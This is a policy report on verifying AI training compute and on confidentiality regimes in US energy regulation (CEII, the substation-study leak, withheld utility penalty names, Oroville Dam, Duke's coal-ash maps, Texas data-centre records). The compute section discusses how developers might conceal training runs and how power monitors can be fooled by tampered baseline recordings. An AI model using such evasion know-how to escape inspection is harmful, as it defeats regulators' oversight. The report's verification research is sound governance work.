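The inspector also has to know which hours count. Under the Commission's guidelines, fine-tuning counts towards the total, while safety tests and failed experiments do not. The difference can be large. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the main logged training runs of two models, but the whole project had an allocation of 9 million.

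### Chip records, cloud bills, power and training logs

A company that wanted to understate its compute could give the inspector false inputs for both methods. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concede that comparing a company's own figures would not detect fraud. Honest estimates by the two methods can also differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach. An inspector therefore needs evidence from outside the company or from equipment the company cannot alter.

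| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | The most operations the declared chips could have performed | What the chips were working on |
| Cloud bills | How many chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long | Work on the customer's own chips |
| Power use | Whether a data centre was as busy as declared, and possibly whether it was training a model | Which model it was, or the exact number of operations |
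| Hashes of training logs | That nobody has changed the logs since | Training that nobody logged |

Cloud companies already collect much of this information to bill their customers. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks is a strong sign of a large training run, and the cloud company can notice it without looking at the customer's code or data. But some AI developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud provider, so their bills are not independent evidence. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU would need other governments' help to get their records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud data as proof of compliance.

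Electricity use is harder to misreport if the inspector owns the meter. The energy figure in *Apertus 1.5* would be no use for checking the reported GPU-hours, because its developers calculated it by multiplying those hours by an assumed 560 watts. Any error in the hours would produce a proportional error in the energy figure.

A meter might also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a whole data centre. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective concealment they tested, it detected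 at least 87% of runs over a day. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. But other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on real hardware, but with only one GPU and a very small model. A sensor on the chip's power cable recorded the current during permitted work, and a program then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If the recordings of permitted work are faulty, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong. An inspector can catch some of these failures by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. But if the operator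 has tampered with the recordings, the monitor can pass this check and still miss hidden training.

Hashes let inspectors check training logs long after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal in which software on each chip saves the weights at intervals and sends a hash of each snapshot to a server that the inspector trusts. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it prevents the developer from swapping in a different snapshot. The inspector later picks a stretch of training, and a computer reruns it from one snapshot to check whether it produces the next.

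*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating a developer's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the declaration was correct. The inspector would not see the training code, but the data centre would need it, and many developers would consider that too great a risk. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive method, in which all data entering or leaving a data centre is hashed and timestamped so that the developer can later show that its declared work matches the record.

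It is harder to prove that a training run did not happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could account for everything its chips did. If the declared work adds up to the full capacity of the data centres, no capacity is left for a secret run. This works only for chips that the inspector knows about, a limit that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges. Regulators would have to look for other chips through chip sales, satellite images and whistleblowers. They may find most of the large clusters, because few companies can afford one big enough to train a frontier model.

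Compute figures are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do. When a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers, the Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller model's total. Regulators can use a verified figure to decide which models to test, but not to predict the results.

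### Voluntary testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested more frontier models than most regulators, although it has no legal power to demand access to them. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". The US government made similar arrangements in August 2024, when both companies agreed to give its AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ExecutiveGov describes as the government's main contact with industry for testing commercial AI.

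In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and test questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement covers research and voluntary standards and gives CAISI no new testing rights.

A voluntary arrangement gives the developer some influence over what the public learns, because a company may not submit its next model to an institute that publishes a damaging result. In May 2024 the UK institute published results for five models identified only by colours. Readers could see roughly what the best models could do, but not whose safeguards had failed. The institute did name Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the United States, by contrast, the government itself reportedly paused CAISI's public reports.

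Both problems would be smaller if the parties settled the terms of publication before the test. The developer could have a fixed number of days to point out trade secrets and dangerous details, but no say over the conclusions.

### Private auditors

Private auditors can add expertise that a small regulator lacks, but the company under audit usually chooses them, decides what they see and may pay them. Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from the energy company Enron for consulting than for auditing, and it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. An AI auditor that takes no money may still depend on the company for access to the company's next model.

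Google's pilot shows how closely the parties can be connected. Google owned the model and the cloud. It had given OpenMined early funding, and it is a member of MLCommons, which supplied the questions for one of the tests. Half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. A regulator could not treat the report as an independent assessment of whether the method is secure, although these ties do not make it unreliable. The report openly describes the pilot's weaknesses, and AVERI's own staff judged the model's answers in AVERI's test.

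A regulator could reduce these conflicts by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a levy on developers. It would also have to set standards for the work, since the Commission warns in its guidelines that outside evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. An enclave helps with part of the problem by hiding the questions from the company, which then cannot object to them or train for them. It does not ensure that anyone publishes the results, and the technical report on Google's pilot gives no scores from either test.

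## How US energy regulators designate information as confidential

Unlike AI oversight, US energy regulation is old enough to show how a confidential system works over twenty years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines, gas pipelines and many dams, began restricting security-sensitive records soon after the attacks of September 2001. Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) is sensitive energy information that the government withholds from the public without classifying it. By 2016 companies were filing more than 7,000 documents a year marked as CEII, according to FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), the rule that still governs the designation.

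### What CEII covers

The name combines two definitions. FERC wrote one of them itself, for critical energy infrastructure information. It covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that meets four conditions:

- it gives details about how companies produce, transport, transmit or distribute energy
- it could be useful to a person planning an attack
- FOIA already exempts it from release
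- it does more than give the general location of a facility

Congress defined critical electric infrastructure information in 2015. The definition covers unclassified information "related to" critical electric infrastructure that a federal agency has produced or received and that FERC or the Secretary of Energy has designated. Critical electric infrastructure means any physical or virtual part of the high-voltage grid whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The statute also protects everything that meets FERC's own definition.

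The difference matters for records that contain no engineering detail. The name of a company that broke a security rule does not describe any equipment, but it is arguably "related to" the grid. Its status as CEII may therefore depend on whether anyone formally designated it.

| | CEII | Classified information | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for secrecy | An attacker could use it | Its release could damage national security | A competitor could use it |
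| Who decides | FERC or the Energy Department | An official with authority to classify | The owner, subject to challenge |
| Who may see it | People with a legitimate need who sign a non-disclosure agreement | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Anyone the owner trusts to keep it |
| FOIA exemption | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Time limit | Five years, renewable | Normally up to 25 years | None while it stays secret |

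A record can be both CEII and a trade secret. A utility with no competitors may have no trade secret in a substation's layout, but the layout can still be CEII.

### From removed files to a federal statute

In October 2001 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) removed documents likely to contain detailed specifications of critical infrastructure from its public files and online library. It told people seeking these documents to file requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA was a poor substitute for public access because it usually exempted such documents from disclosure. An agency also cannot release a record under FOIA to one person, such as a landowner beside a pipeline, and refuse it to everyone else. In 2003 FERC therefore created a separate process for people with a legitimate need for the documents. By 2016 this process was receiving about 200 requests a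 year from a range of requesters, including utilities, academics, landowners and public interest groups.

Congress gave the system a specific statutory basis in December 2015 through the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act (FAST Act). The Act exempts CEII from FOIA and overrides state and local disclosure laws. It also required FERC to write criteria for designation, set sanctions for officials who leak the information, and help companies and governments share it. FERC adopted the resulting rule in November 2016.

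The Energy Department can designate CEII independently of FERC. It published its procedures in the Federal Register in March 2020 as *Critical Electric Infrastructure Information; New Administrative Procedures*. The department uses FERC's criteria but expects companies to send it nearly all its CEII voluntarily. It may often designate material before receiving it, after agreeing with the company what the submission will contain. Early designation reassures companies that could otherwise refuse to submit information, but it means an official promises secrecy before reading the document.

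Earthjustice, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the consumer group Public Citizen objected that only FERC could set procedures, and that the department had met industry representatives before proposing the rule. The department replied that the statute required it to follow FERC's criteria but not FERC's procedures, and that it had published a summary of the meeting.

### How a designation works

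Suppose a utility sends the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) a study of the effects of a failure at one of its substations. The utility files the full study and a public version with the sensitive parts redacted. It must explain how each redacted part meets the definition of critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), and state and justify how long those parts should stay confidential. If it does not, FERC may refuse the designation and release the study. FERC also warns companies that it has a "continuing concern for CEII filing abuses" and may reject applications that mislabel information. The concern has some basis, since utilities and agencies have claimed that CEII covers dam safety reports and maps of the areas a coal-ash spill could flood.

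This procedure is stricter on paper than California's, which lets a developer redact a safety framework without sending the state the original. But FERC keeps the study out of public view without deciding whether the utility's claim of confidentiality is valid, and it may not assess the utility's reasons for years. An official called the CEII Coordinator makes the decision in consultation with technical staff, and may not consider the claim until someone asks for the study.

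A designation lasts up to five years unless the coordinator renews it, but even after it lapses, FERC keeps treating the study as secret until the coordinator decides otherwise. Before removing a designation, the coordinator must give the utility at least five business days to object. If the coordinator overrules the objection, the utility gets at least five more business days before the release. The rule on duration does not require FERC to tell the public that a designation has lapsed.

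A researcher, or a company that wants to connect a wind farm to the grid, can ask to see the study and sign a non-disclosure agreement. FERC has versions of the agreement for consultants, journalists, and state and federal officials. Someone who breaks it may lose the right to appear before FERC and may face civil or criminal penalties. This access is useful for planning but much less useful for holding anyone to account, because a journalist who signs cannot report what the study contains.

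If the coordinator refuses a request, the requester can appeal to FERC's general counsel and then go to a federal district court.

In June 2026 a group of grid operators and utilities asked FERC to tighten this system, in Indicated ISO/RTOs' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026). They argue that the coordinators rely on each company's own justification instead of a uniform standard, which can lead to inconsistent designations. They also want people who receive CEII to prove that they store it securely. Critics of secrecy also complain about inconsistency, but they want it fixed by releasing more information.

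According to the petition, FERC also cannot designate information that its staff read but never take into their custody. An AI regulator that inspects a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy would likewise need another legal basis to bind its inspectors to secrecy.

### The 2014 leak

The best evidence for the CEII designation is a leak that happened before Congress wrote the designation into law. In early 2013 FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, asked staff to identify the country's most critical substations and simulate their failure. By mid-April staff had given him scenarios in which the grid collapsed. Wellinghoff wanted utilities to protect the sites, so he shared some or all of the work with companies and federal officials. Staff feared that terrorists could use the work. They said Wellinghoff let them treat it as CEII and require people who viewed it to sign non-disclosure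 agreements, but he later said he had not known about the agreements.

In March 2014, after Wellinghoff had left office, the Wall Street Journal reported the study's main finding. According to the Associated Press' summary in *Gov't says report on power grid threats mishandled* (2014), attackers could cause blackouts across the country by disabling just nine substations. The Energy Department's inspector general opened an inquiry into this leak and another leak about an attack on a Californian substation. That April, the inspector general issued an early warning, *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014).

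The full report, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), called FERC's controls "severely lacking". FERC had gone nearly a year without getting a formal review of whether the study was classified. Staff said nobody had trained them on FERC's CEII guidelines, and some of those involved did not know the guidelines. Wellinghoff admitted discussing the general nature of the weaknesses with at least one journalist but denied releasing specifics. He considered the study unclassified because staff had drawn it from public sources. The inspector general found that emails from the time supported the staff's version of events, but could not fully reconcile it with Wellinghoff's because FERC's records held no emails from his email account for October and November 2013.

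In August 2014 the Energy Department decided the study was not classified after all. Its collapse scenarios assumed that power plants were running at their peak, that every safety system failed, and that nobody could restore the substations. Even then, parts of the grid would have kept working as separate islands. FERC staff had told the department the scenarios were "hypothetical", though some of them had earlier described presentations of the same work as showing potentially devastating effects. The public had no way to judge which description was right. The inspector general concluded that the staff had, intentionally or not, discredited their own study.

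The leak still supports the case for some secrecy. Even if the predicted blackout was exaggerated, a list of the most important substations would save an attacker a lot of work. E&E News' *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid* quoted a senior FERC official who said the analysis did not exist outside the agency and could give attackers a "very nice road map". Utilities needed the list to protect the sites, but officials feared that classifying it would stop them from sharing it with the industry. The inspector general thought security clearances for utility staff could have solved this. CEII is simpler, because an engineer only needs to sign an agreement.

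The Energy Department advised FERC to ask Congress for specific legal protection, and the 2015 statute provided it. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* called the CEII provisions "both a vindication and a rebuke" of Wellinghoff's campaign to publicise the danger of sabotage. The provisions might not have stopped a leak like this one. The inspector general had found that nobody could penalise a person who disclosed such information after leaving the government. The statute requires sanctions for officials and agents of FERC and the Energy Department, and the non-disclosure agreement binds those who sign it, but a former official who signed nothing might still not be covered by either.

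### The names of utilities that broke cybersecurity rules

FERC delegates much of the work of keeping the grid reliable to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded non-profit. NERC writes standards, which FERC approves, and fines companies that break them. Its cybersecurity standards cover matters such as background checks, software updates and staff training. To impose a fine, NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC, and the fine takes effect on the 31st day unless the company or FERC seeks a review.

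FERC's rules require the notice to name the company. They also make the notice public once NERC files it, unless the case relates to a cybersecurity incident or publication would endanger the grid. In 2006, FERC said this exception was for a "limited situation". From July 2010, however, NERC asked FERC to treat the company's name as CEII in every cybersecurity notice but one. In that case, a federal power agency had argued that FERC could not fine a federal body, so the decision made no sense without the name. In the public versions of all the other notices, the company was called an "unidentified registered entity".

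For eight years FERC did not rule on any of these requests. In April 2018 Michael Mabee, who had spent two decades processing FOIA requests for the federal government, asked FERC for the company's name in one case. FERC refused in May but released the name, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), in August after he appealed, according to Secure the Grid's *COVERUP UPDATE*, Mabee's own chronology. He then asked for the names in hundreds of other cases, and NERC and the utilities' trade associations objected. When Mabee requested a copy of any agreement between FERC and NERC to withhold the names, FERC found no such record.

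The requests led staff at FERC and NERC to propose a new format for penalty notices in August 2019, set out in FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019). NERC would publish a cover letter with the company's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the fine, and would keep everything else secret. NERC would file the notice only after the company had fixed the problem, and could still ask FERC to withhold a name in unusual cases.

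The staff presented this as an improvement in security as well as openness. The existing notices hid the company's name but described the violation in some detail, so an attacker who learned or guessed the name would have known both the company and its violation. The staff accepted that named companies might see more phishing emails and attempts to scan their systems, but did not think the cover letter would help anyone mount "an informed, focused attack".

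The staff received 77 sets of comments. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, and four other industry groups argued that openness "also can benefit malicious actors". In 2020 the staff abandoned the proposal and made the whole notice secret, Utility Dive reported.

| What the public could see | 2010 to 2020 | 2019 proposal | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name | No | Yes | No |
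| Standard broken | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size of the fine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of the violation | In part | No | No |

Mabee had asked for one more fact about each case, but the public ended up with no information about the cases. People could no longer learn even that NERC had fined an unnamed company for failing to train its staff.

### The argument for withholding everything

The case for the 2020 decision has three premises:

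1. Attackers can combine scattered facts, so even a name, a standard and a fine could help them.
2. Substantial fines deter violations without publicity.
3. The law gives the public no role in enforcing the standards.

If all three are true, publishing the notices creates a danger without helping enforcement. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen replied that journalists had already tested the danger by naming fined utilities, and told Utility Dive, "I'm not seeing hackers united in taking down these systems." In 2019, news reports named Duke Energy and PG&E among the utilities that NERC had fined, and nobody reported a surge of attacks on either company.

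The mosaic theory, as the claim that attackers can combine scattered facts is often called, is true in general. The substation study is a good example, since Wellinghoff said it came from public sources and staff still thought it dangerous. But the theory can justify withholding almost anything, because almost any fact could be useful when combined with another. It should therefore carry weight only if the regulator can say which facts an attacker would combine, what the attacker would learn, and whether that could be learned more easily elsewhere.

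The 2019 proposal does well on this test. NERC already publishes a list of the companies it regulates, 1,744 by Mabee's count, with the functions each performs on the grid. An attacker can use it to find a company that runs power lines. The cover letter would have added that the company once broke, for example, the standard on personnel and training, and had since fixed the problem. This might suggest that its security was generally poor, but it would not tell the attacker how to get in. A description of unpatched software on a named company's control system would be far more useful to the attacker, and the proposal would have kept that secret.

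Slocum's evidence supports the same conclusion but is weak. It covers only two companies, Duke and PG&E, and both are large enough to attract attackers even if they aren't named. Utilities also do not report every attack, and a skilled intruder would try not to be noticed. FERC has since released many more names, but it chose those it considered least risky. A better test would compare attacks on named and unnamed companies of similar size, before and after the names were released. Still, Slocum offered some evidence, while the staff based their claim that the comments "demonstrate" a risk on predictions by companies that wanted to keep their names out of the news.

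The 2026 petition updates the mosaic theory by citing the power of new AI tools. It warns that disclosures that look harmless individually may become dangerous when someone uses advanced techniques to analyse them together. These tools do make it easier to combine facts, which is a reason to be more careful with technical details, but they don't make every fact equally useful. An AI developer could use the same argument to withhold any number in a safety report, and a regulator should ask the developer the same questions about what an attacker would learn.

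The claim that fines are enough is harder to judge. A FERC spokesperson told Utility Dive that the law relies "primarily on the prospect of substantial penalties – not public scrutiny". The experience of Duke and PG&E does not test this, because a lack of attacks does not show whether publicity made either company more careful. Slocum points out that utilities recover almost all their cybersecurity spending from customers through electricity prices. Mabee (2025), in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee*, adds that several have also tried to recover the cost of the fines. A fine that customers pay is a weak deterrent, and customers who do not know about it cannot object. Slocum also thinks that utilities fear embarrassment in front of shareholders. If so, publicity would deter them too, which the spokesperson's word "primarily" allows for.

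The claim about the public's role is correct in the narrow sense that only the fined company or FERC itself can start a review of a penalty. But people don't need a role in enforcement to request a record under FOIA. The premise would also justify far more secrecy than FERC practises. When a company breaks a grid operations standard, such as the one on trimming trees near power lines, NERC normally names it in a public notice, although the public has no greater role in enforcing that standard. Only a security risk could explain the difference, so the third premise depends on the first.

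Other people have legitimate uses for the names. State regulators who approve a utility's prices might want to know whether it is asking customers to pay for its own violations. In a letter quoted in Michael Mabee's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Lays Down on the Job*, US Representative Ann McLane Kuster told FERC that customers were "left in the dark" about whether their utility met the standards. She thought more openness about violations could improve compliance. FERC could tell state regulators the names in confidence, but customers and investors would still have to rely on those regulators.

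### Mabee v. FERC

Mabee sued FERC in the federal district court in Washington in November 2019. His three requests covered 253 case files and about 1,500 companies, many of them listed together in spreadsheets. In January 2020 the court ordered FERC to process at least ten files a month. FERC finished two years later, having released 141 names and withheld 1,349, about nine in ten.

FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that, in deciding whether to release a company's name, staff considered how much the public notice already revealed, how serious the violation was, whether the company had fixed it and since passed an audit, how long ago NERC had filed the notice, and how useful the name would be to an attacker. These are sensible questions, and some of the answers should change with time. FERC also noted that Mabee had not challenged its assessment of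 any particular company, but this would have been difficult for him to do without knowing which company it was.

Mabee's best evidence of inconsistency is two notices that NERC filed on the same day in July 2010. Both concerned the standard on personnel and training, and in both NERC said that the company had fixed the problem. FERC released one company's name in September 2019, but in January 2021 it refused to release the other. Some detail in the public notices may explain the difference, but a violation that a company corrected more than a decade ago reveals little about its defences today.

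FERC relies on two exemptions. Exemption 3 applies to records that another statute protects, and FERC argues that the 2015 statute protects the names as CEII. Mabee replies that an agency that releases some names and withholds others is using its own discretion, which Exemption 3 is meant to limit. This argument is not very strong, because an agency applying a fixed standard case by case will also release some records and withhold others.

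Mabee's argument about designation is better. He says nothing in the case files shows that FERC ever designated the names as CEII, or that NERC asked it to renew a designation after five years. FERC (2022) insisted that it had "properly designated" them. If the court agrees with Mabee, FERC could still argue that the names meet its own definition of critical energy infrastructure information, which the statute also protects. But that definition requires specific engineering, vulnerability or design information. FERC also noted in its 2016 rule that information that simply names a facility is not CEII, though naming a company that has broken a security standard reveals more than naming a facility.

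The other exemption, 7(F), covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. It does not depend on a CEII designation, so FERC could keep the names secret even if it lost the argument about CEII. FERC argues that giving a name to Mabee means giving it to everyone, including attackers. Mabee answers that either the companies have fixed their violations and the names are harmless, or FERC and NERC have misled the public about the repairs. This answer overlooks the possibility that a past violation reveals a lasting weakness, though that becomes less plausible each year.

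In January 2024 FERC gave the court ten sample notices to read in private, which let a judge compare FERC's claims with the full text. Neither Mabee nor the public could do this. The case was still undecided in January 2025, when Mabee filed his fifth declaration. The names stay secret while the case continues, so for more than five years the delay had the same effect for the public as a ruling for FERC.

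## Safety and location records withheld as infrastructure secrets

People who live below a damaged dam or beside a pit of toxic ash may need to know when to leave their homes, whereas a customer is in no immediate danger from not knowing that their electricity company once broke a training rule. In 2017, the operators of such sites in California and North Carolina cited infrastructure security to withhold records about these dangers. In 2026, a Texas agency gave the same reason for withholding the locations of data centres.

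An official may refuse to release a safety record out of caution, after working out how an attacker could use particular details in it. The official may instead refuse out of habit, putting a security label on every record of a certain type without checking the contents. The refusal is an abuse if the official uses security as a pretext to hide a mistake or avoid an argument. Outsiders seldom see the official's reasoning, so they have to judge from how much the official withheld, when the official began withholding it, and how much of it later proved publishable.

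### Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest in the United States, at 770 feet. On 7 February 2017 a large hole opened in its main spillway, the concrete chute that carries surplus water down from the lake. The lake kept rising, and five days later water ran for the first time over the emergency spillway, a concrete lip at the top of a bare hillside. The hillside eroded so badly that the county sheriff, Kory Honea, ordered 188,000 people downstream to evacuate. They returned within days, and there were no reported deaths.

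The Sacramento Bee soon asked the state's Department of Water Resources, which runs the dam, for design specifications, inspection reports and the results of rock sampling. Outside engineers had told the newspaper that such records would probably explain the failure. *State blocks review of Oroville Dam crisis* (Sabalow and Kasler, 2017) reports that the department refused, citing security provisions in state and federal law.

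One critical document entered the public record anyway, when the department filed a report by its independent consultants in March with FERC, which licenses the dam. The consultants doubted that the state could finish the repairs in a single season and described design flaws that may have caused the main spillway to fail. Until then the department had been telling the public that it could finish the repairs by 1 November and that it did not know the likely cause of the failure.

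After the Bee wrote about the report, the department's acting director, Bill Croyle, said it "shouldn't have been made public", and the department began filing subsequent reports under seal as CEII. By 12 April the sealed reports included two more from the consultants, one on the spillway gates and one on safety compliance. The department also treated the repair contract documents as CEII. Sheriff Honea supported the secrecy, saying people could use the design of such structures "to create havoc or harm".

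Doug LaMalfa, the area's member of Congress, learned that he would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the sealed reports. He called this offensive because it could have prevented him from warning his constituents of a danger.

Many other records could be in the same position as the Oroville reports. Sabalow and Kasler cite FERC's figure of about 7,000 CEII filings a year, though that figure does not measure how many of the claims were unjustified.

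State lawmakers, local officials and newspaper editorials pressed the department to publish, and on 24 April it released the consultants' two later reports. The Associated Press (2017) found them largely intact, with short redactions that seemed to cover specific physical weak points. In the published parts, the consultants wrote that the main spillway had probably failed because water entered through cracks in the concrete, scoured holes underneath and lifted off the slabs. The last reported repairs to the cracks were in 2009. The consultants urged the state to replace at least the upper part of the spillway instead of patching it, and the state agreed. A spokeswoman for the department called their finding on the cause speculative.

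They also asked the state to consider replacing the emergency spillway with a full concrete chute and floodgates. Conservation groups had been calling for a stronger emergency spillway since at least 2005, so the reports supported a warning that the authorities had not acted on for twelve years.

Nobody quoted in either account pointed to any harm from the first report, which had been public for several weeks. That is a short time, and neither account describes anyone looking for harm. The redactions are better evidence, because they show that the department could separate the dangerous details from the rest, as an engineer quoted in the Bee had suggested, and that those details took up little space.

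Habit is a poor explanation for sealing whole reports, because the department had filed the first one openly and began sealing them only after a newspaper used it to contradict officials. The timing suggests abuse but does not prove it, since an official alarmed by technical details in the first report might have sealed the next ones entirely while deciding what to redact. Caution is enough to explain the passages that remained redacted in April.

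Officials also withheld records on grounds other than infrastructure security. The Bee had asked for the governor's internal messages about the crisis and received 1,827 emails, most of them links to news stories, copies of press releases and memos calling officials to meetings. The governor's lawyers withheld others as legal advice, correspondence or records of how officials reached decisions. With tighter rules on CEII, the public would have seen the engineering findings sooner, but not how the governor's office handled the evacuation.

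### Duke Energy's coal-ash maps

Coal ash, the residue from burning coal, can contain lead, arsenic and mercury. Many power companies store it in ponds behind earth walls. In 2008 a wall failed at a plant in Kingston, Tennessee, and the spill covered more than 300 acres. The EPA responded in 2015 with a rule requiring companies to post safety information about their ash ponds on a public website. For ponds whose failure could do serious harm, the information must include an emergency plan with a map of the area that would flood.

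Duke Energy, then the country's largest electric company, posted its plans for more than a dozen sites in Indiana, Kentucky and North Carolina with the flood maps blacked out. Duke was required to publish the plans, but it decided for itself what to redact, and no agency had approved the redactions. The operator at Oroville, by contrast, had to send the full reports to FERC and ask for secrecy.

In September 2017, a Duke spokeswoman said the company had not posted its maps because it believed it was complying with state law on information about critical infrastructure. According to the Associated Press (2017), she did not name the law or explain how a state law could excuse a company from a federal duty to publish. The news agency found that all four of the other utilities it checked had posted their maps. Two environmental groups, the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, said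 Duke was the only utility in the country that had not.

The law center sent Duke ten formal notices of intent to sue. Two days later the company said it would release the maps, and it published them more than two weeks after that. WFAE's *Duke Changes Mind; Will Post Coal Ash Disaster Maps* quotes George Hamrick, a senior vice president, who said that Duke had reviewed what other utilities posted and now agreed that it was "appropriate to post additional information". He did not mention the threatened lawsuit, repeat the security argument, or claim that the other utilities' maps had put anyone at risk.

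Southern Environmental Law Center's *Maps released by Duke Energy outline extent of damage* (2017) summarises the predictions for several sites in North Carolina.

| Site | Extent of the flood | Greatest depth or rise | Buildings flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 20 miles along the Catawba River and into Lake Wylie | 10.5 feet | 55 homes |
| Belews Creek | More than 27 miles of the Dan River | 33.6 feet | 88 homes, churches and businesses |
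| Cliffside | 20 miles along the Broad River | 18 feet | 27 homes |
| Marshall | Miles of shoreline on Lake Norman | 5.5 feet | 46 homes |

Near the Marshall site, the flood would also cut off residents on two peninsulas. They would want to know this before a wall failed, because afterwards they could not leave by road. The danger was realistic, since in 2014 a drainage pipe under another Duke ash pond had collapsed and ash had coated 70 miles of the Dan River.

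Publication also let outsiders check the maps. The law center was a useful reader because, as Duke's opponent, it had every reason to look for faults. It noticed that the Allen map left out a fire station in the flood's path, and that the flood from Cliffside would reach the intake for a water system with almost 33,000 customers. It also found that the Roxboro maps were dated 2010, while the others in the state were dated 2016.

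A flood map could help an attacker choose the pond whose failure would do the most damage. It would not help the attacker break the pond's wall, and much of what it shows follows from the terrain. Residents and rescue services have far more to gain from the map than an attacker does.

The evidence that Duke's claim was weak is stronger than the evidence about why Duke made it. Duke may have applied a general rule about infrastructure without checking whether it covered these maps, or it may have known the maps were alarming and given up an excuse once somebody tested it. Its quick retreat fits both explanations equally well, though the first is more charitable. It is hard to believe that Duke was acting out of caution, because a company that had identified a real danger would have been able to say which law applied and would probably not have dropped the claim within days.

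### The counties and water regions of Texas data centres

In 2025 the Texas legislature told the Public Utility Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, to collect information on water and electricity use by data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Hunt (2026), in *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*, reports that less than a third of the state's 341 data centres had replied by June. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported replies from 28 companies with 92 facilities, some still in development, and quoted a legislator who called participation "pretty pathetic". In September the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating hundreds of developments that had not answered the state's compulsory water surveys, according to KRIS 6 News' *Texas AG Ken Paxton investigates hundreds of data centers over water use* (2026).

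On 5 October the commission sued Paxton's office to keep some of the survey data it had collected secret. Martinez and Goldenstein (2026), in *PUC sues Paxton's office over release of data center records*, explain that the dispute covers only two answers: the county where a facility is located and the regional water planning area around it. Texas has 254 counties and 16 water planning areas, so neither answer comes close to giving a facility's address.

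The survey also covers electricity use, expected peak demand, water sources, cooling technology and the utilities that serve each facility. The commission argues that these details become sensitive when combined with the facility's county and could aid terrorists. It asks a judge in Travis County to exempt the two answers from disclosure under the Texas Homeland Security Act, but does not ask to keep the whole survey secret.

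Paxton's office had taken the opposite view. KICKS 105's *Rural Texans Demand Transparency* describes the commission's suit as a challenge to the office's rulings that the records are open to the public. Those rulings were the latest in the dispute when the commission asked the court to overturn their effect.

The commission had a similar dispute a year earlier. A 2023 law requires cryptocurrency mines that can draw more than 75 megawatts to register with the commission, and journalists asked for the mines' names, locations, owners and power consumption. In May 2025 Paxton's office largely sided with the journalists, and in June the commission sued. According to Straight Arrow News (2025), whose reporter is named in the lawsuit, the office reasoned that the commission had "failed to demonstrate" that the records identified technical details of particular weaknesses that terrorists could exploit.

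Those words follow the Texas Government Code's *Confidentiality of Certain Information Relating to Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which makes a document, or part of one, confidential if it identifies "the technical details of particular vulnerabilities" to terrorism or to a hostile act by a foreign adversary. On its face, the name of a county is not such a detail. In an earlier ruling about a city's records, the Texas Attorney General wrote that information does not become confidential under the Act merely because it relates to security concerns. The Texas standard is much narrower than the federal definition of CEII, which can cover anything "related to" critical electric infrastructure.

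The commission's worry is still reasonable, because the grid has to keep supply and demand in balance and a very large customer that suddenly switches off can disturb it. In the 2025 case the commission warned that attackers might manipulate the supply of reliable electricity. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Straight Arrow News that there was some "credence" to this but favoured publication because better information makes the market work better. Ed Hirs, an energy economist, called that lawsuit "a ridiculous spectacle". Both noted that data on power plants, which matter at least as much to the grid, are already public.

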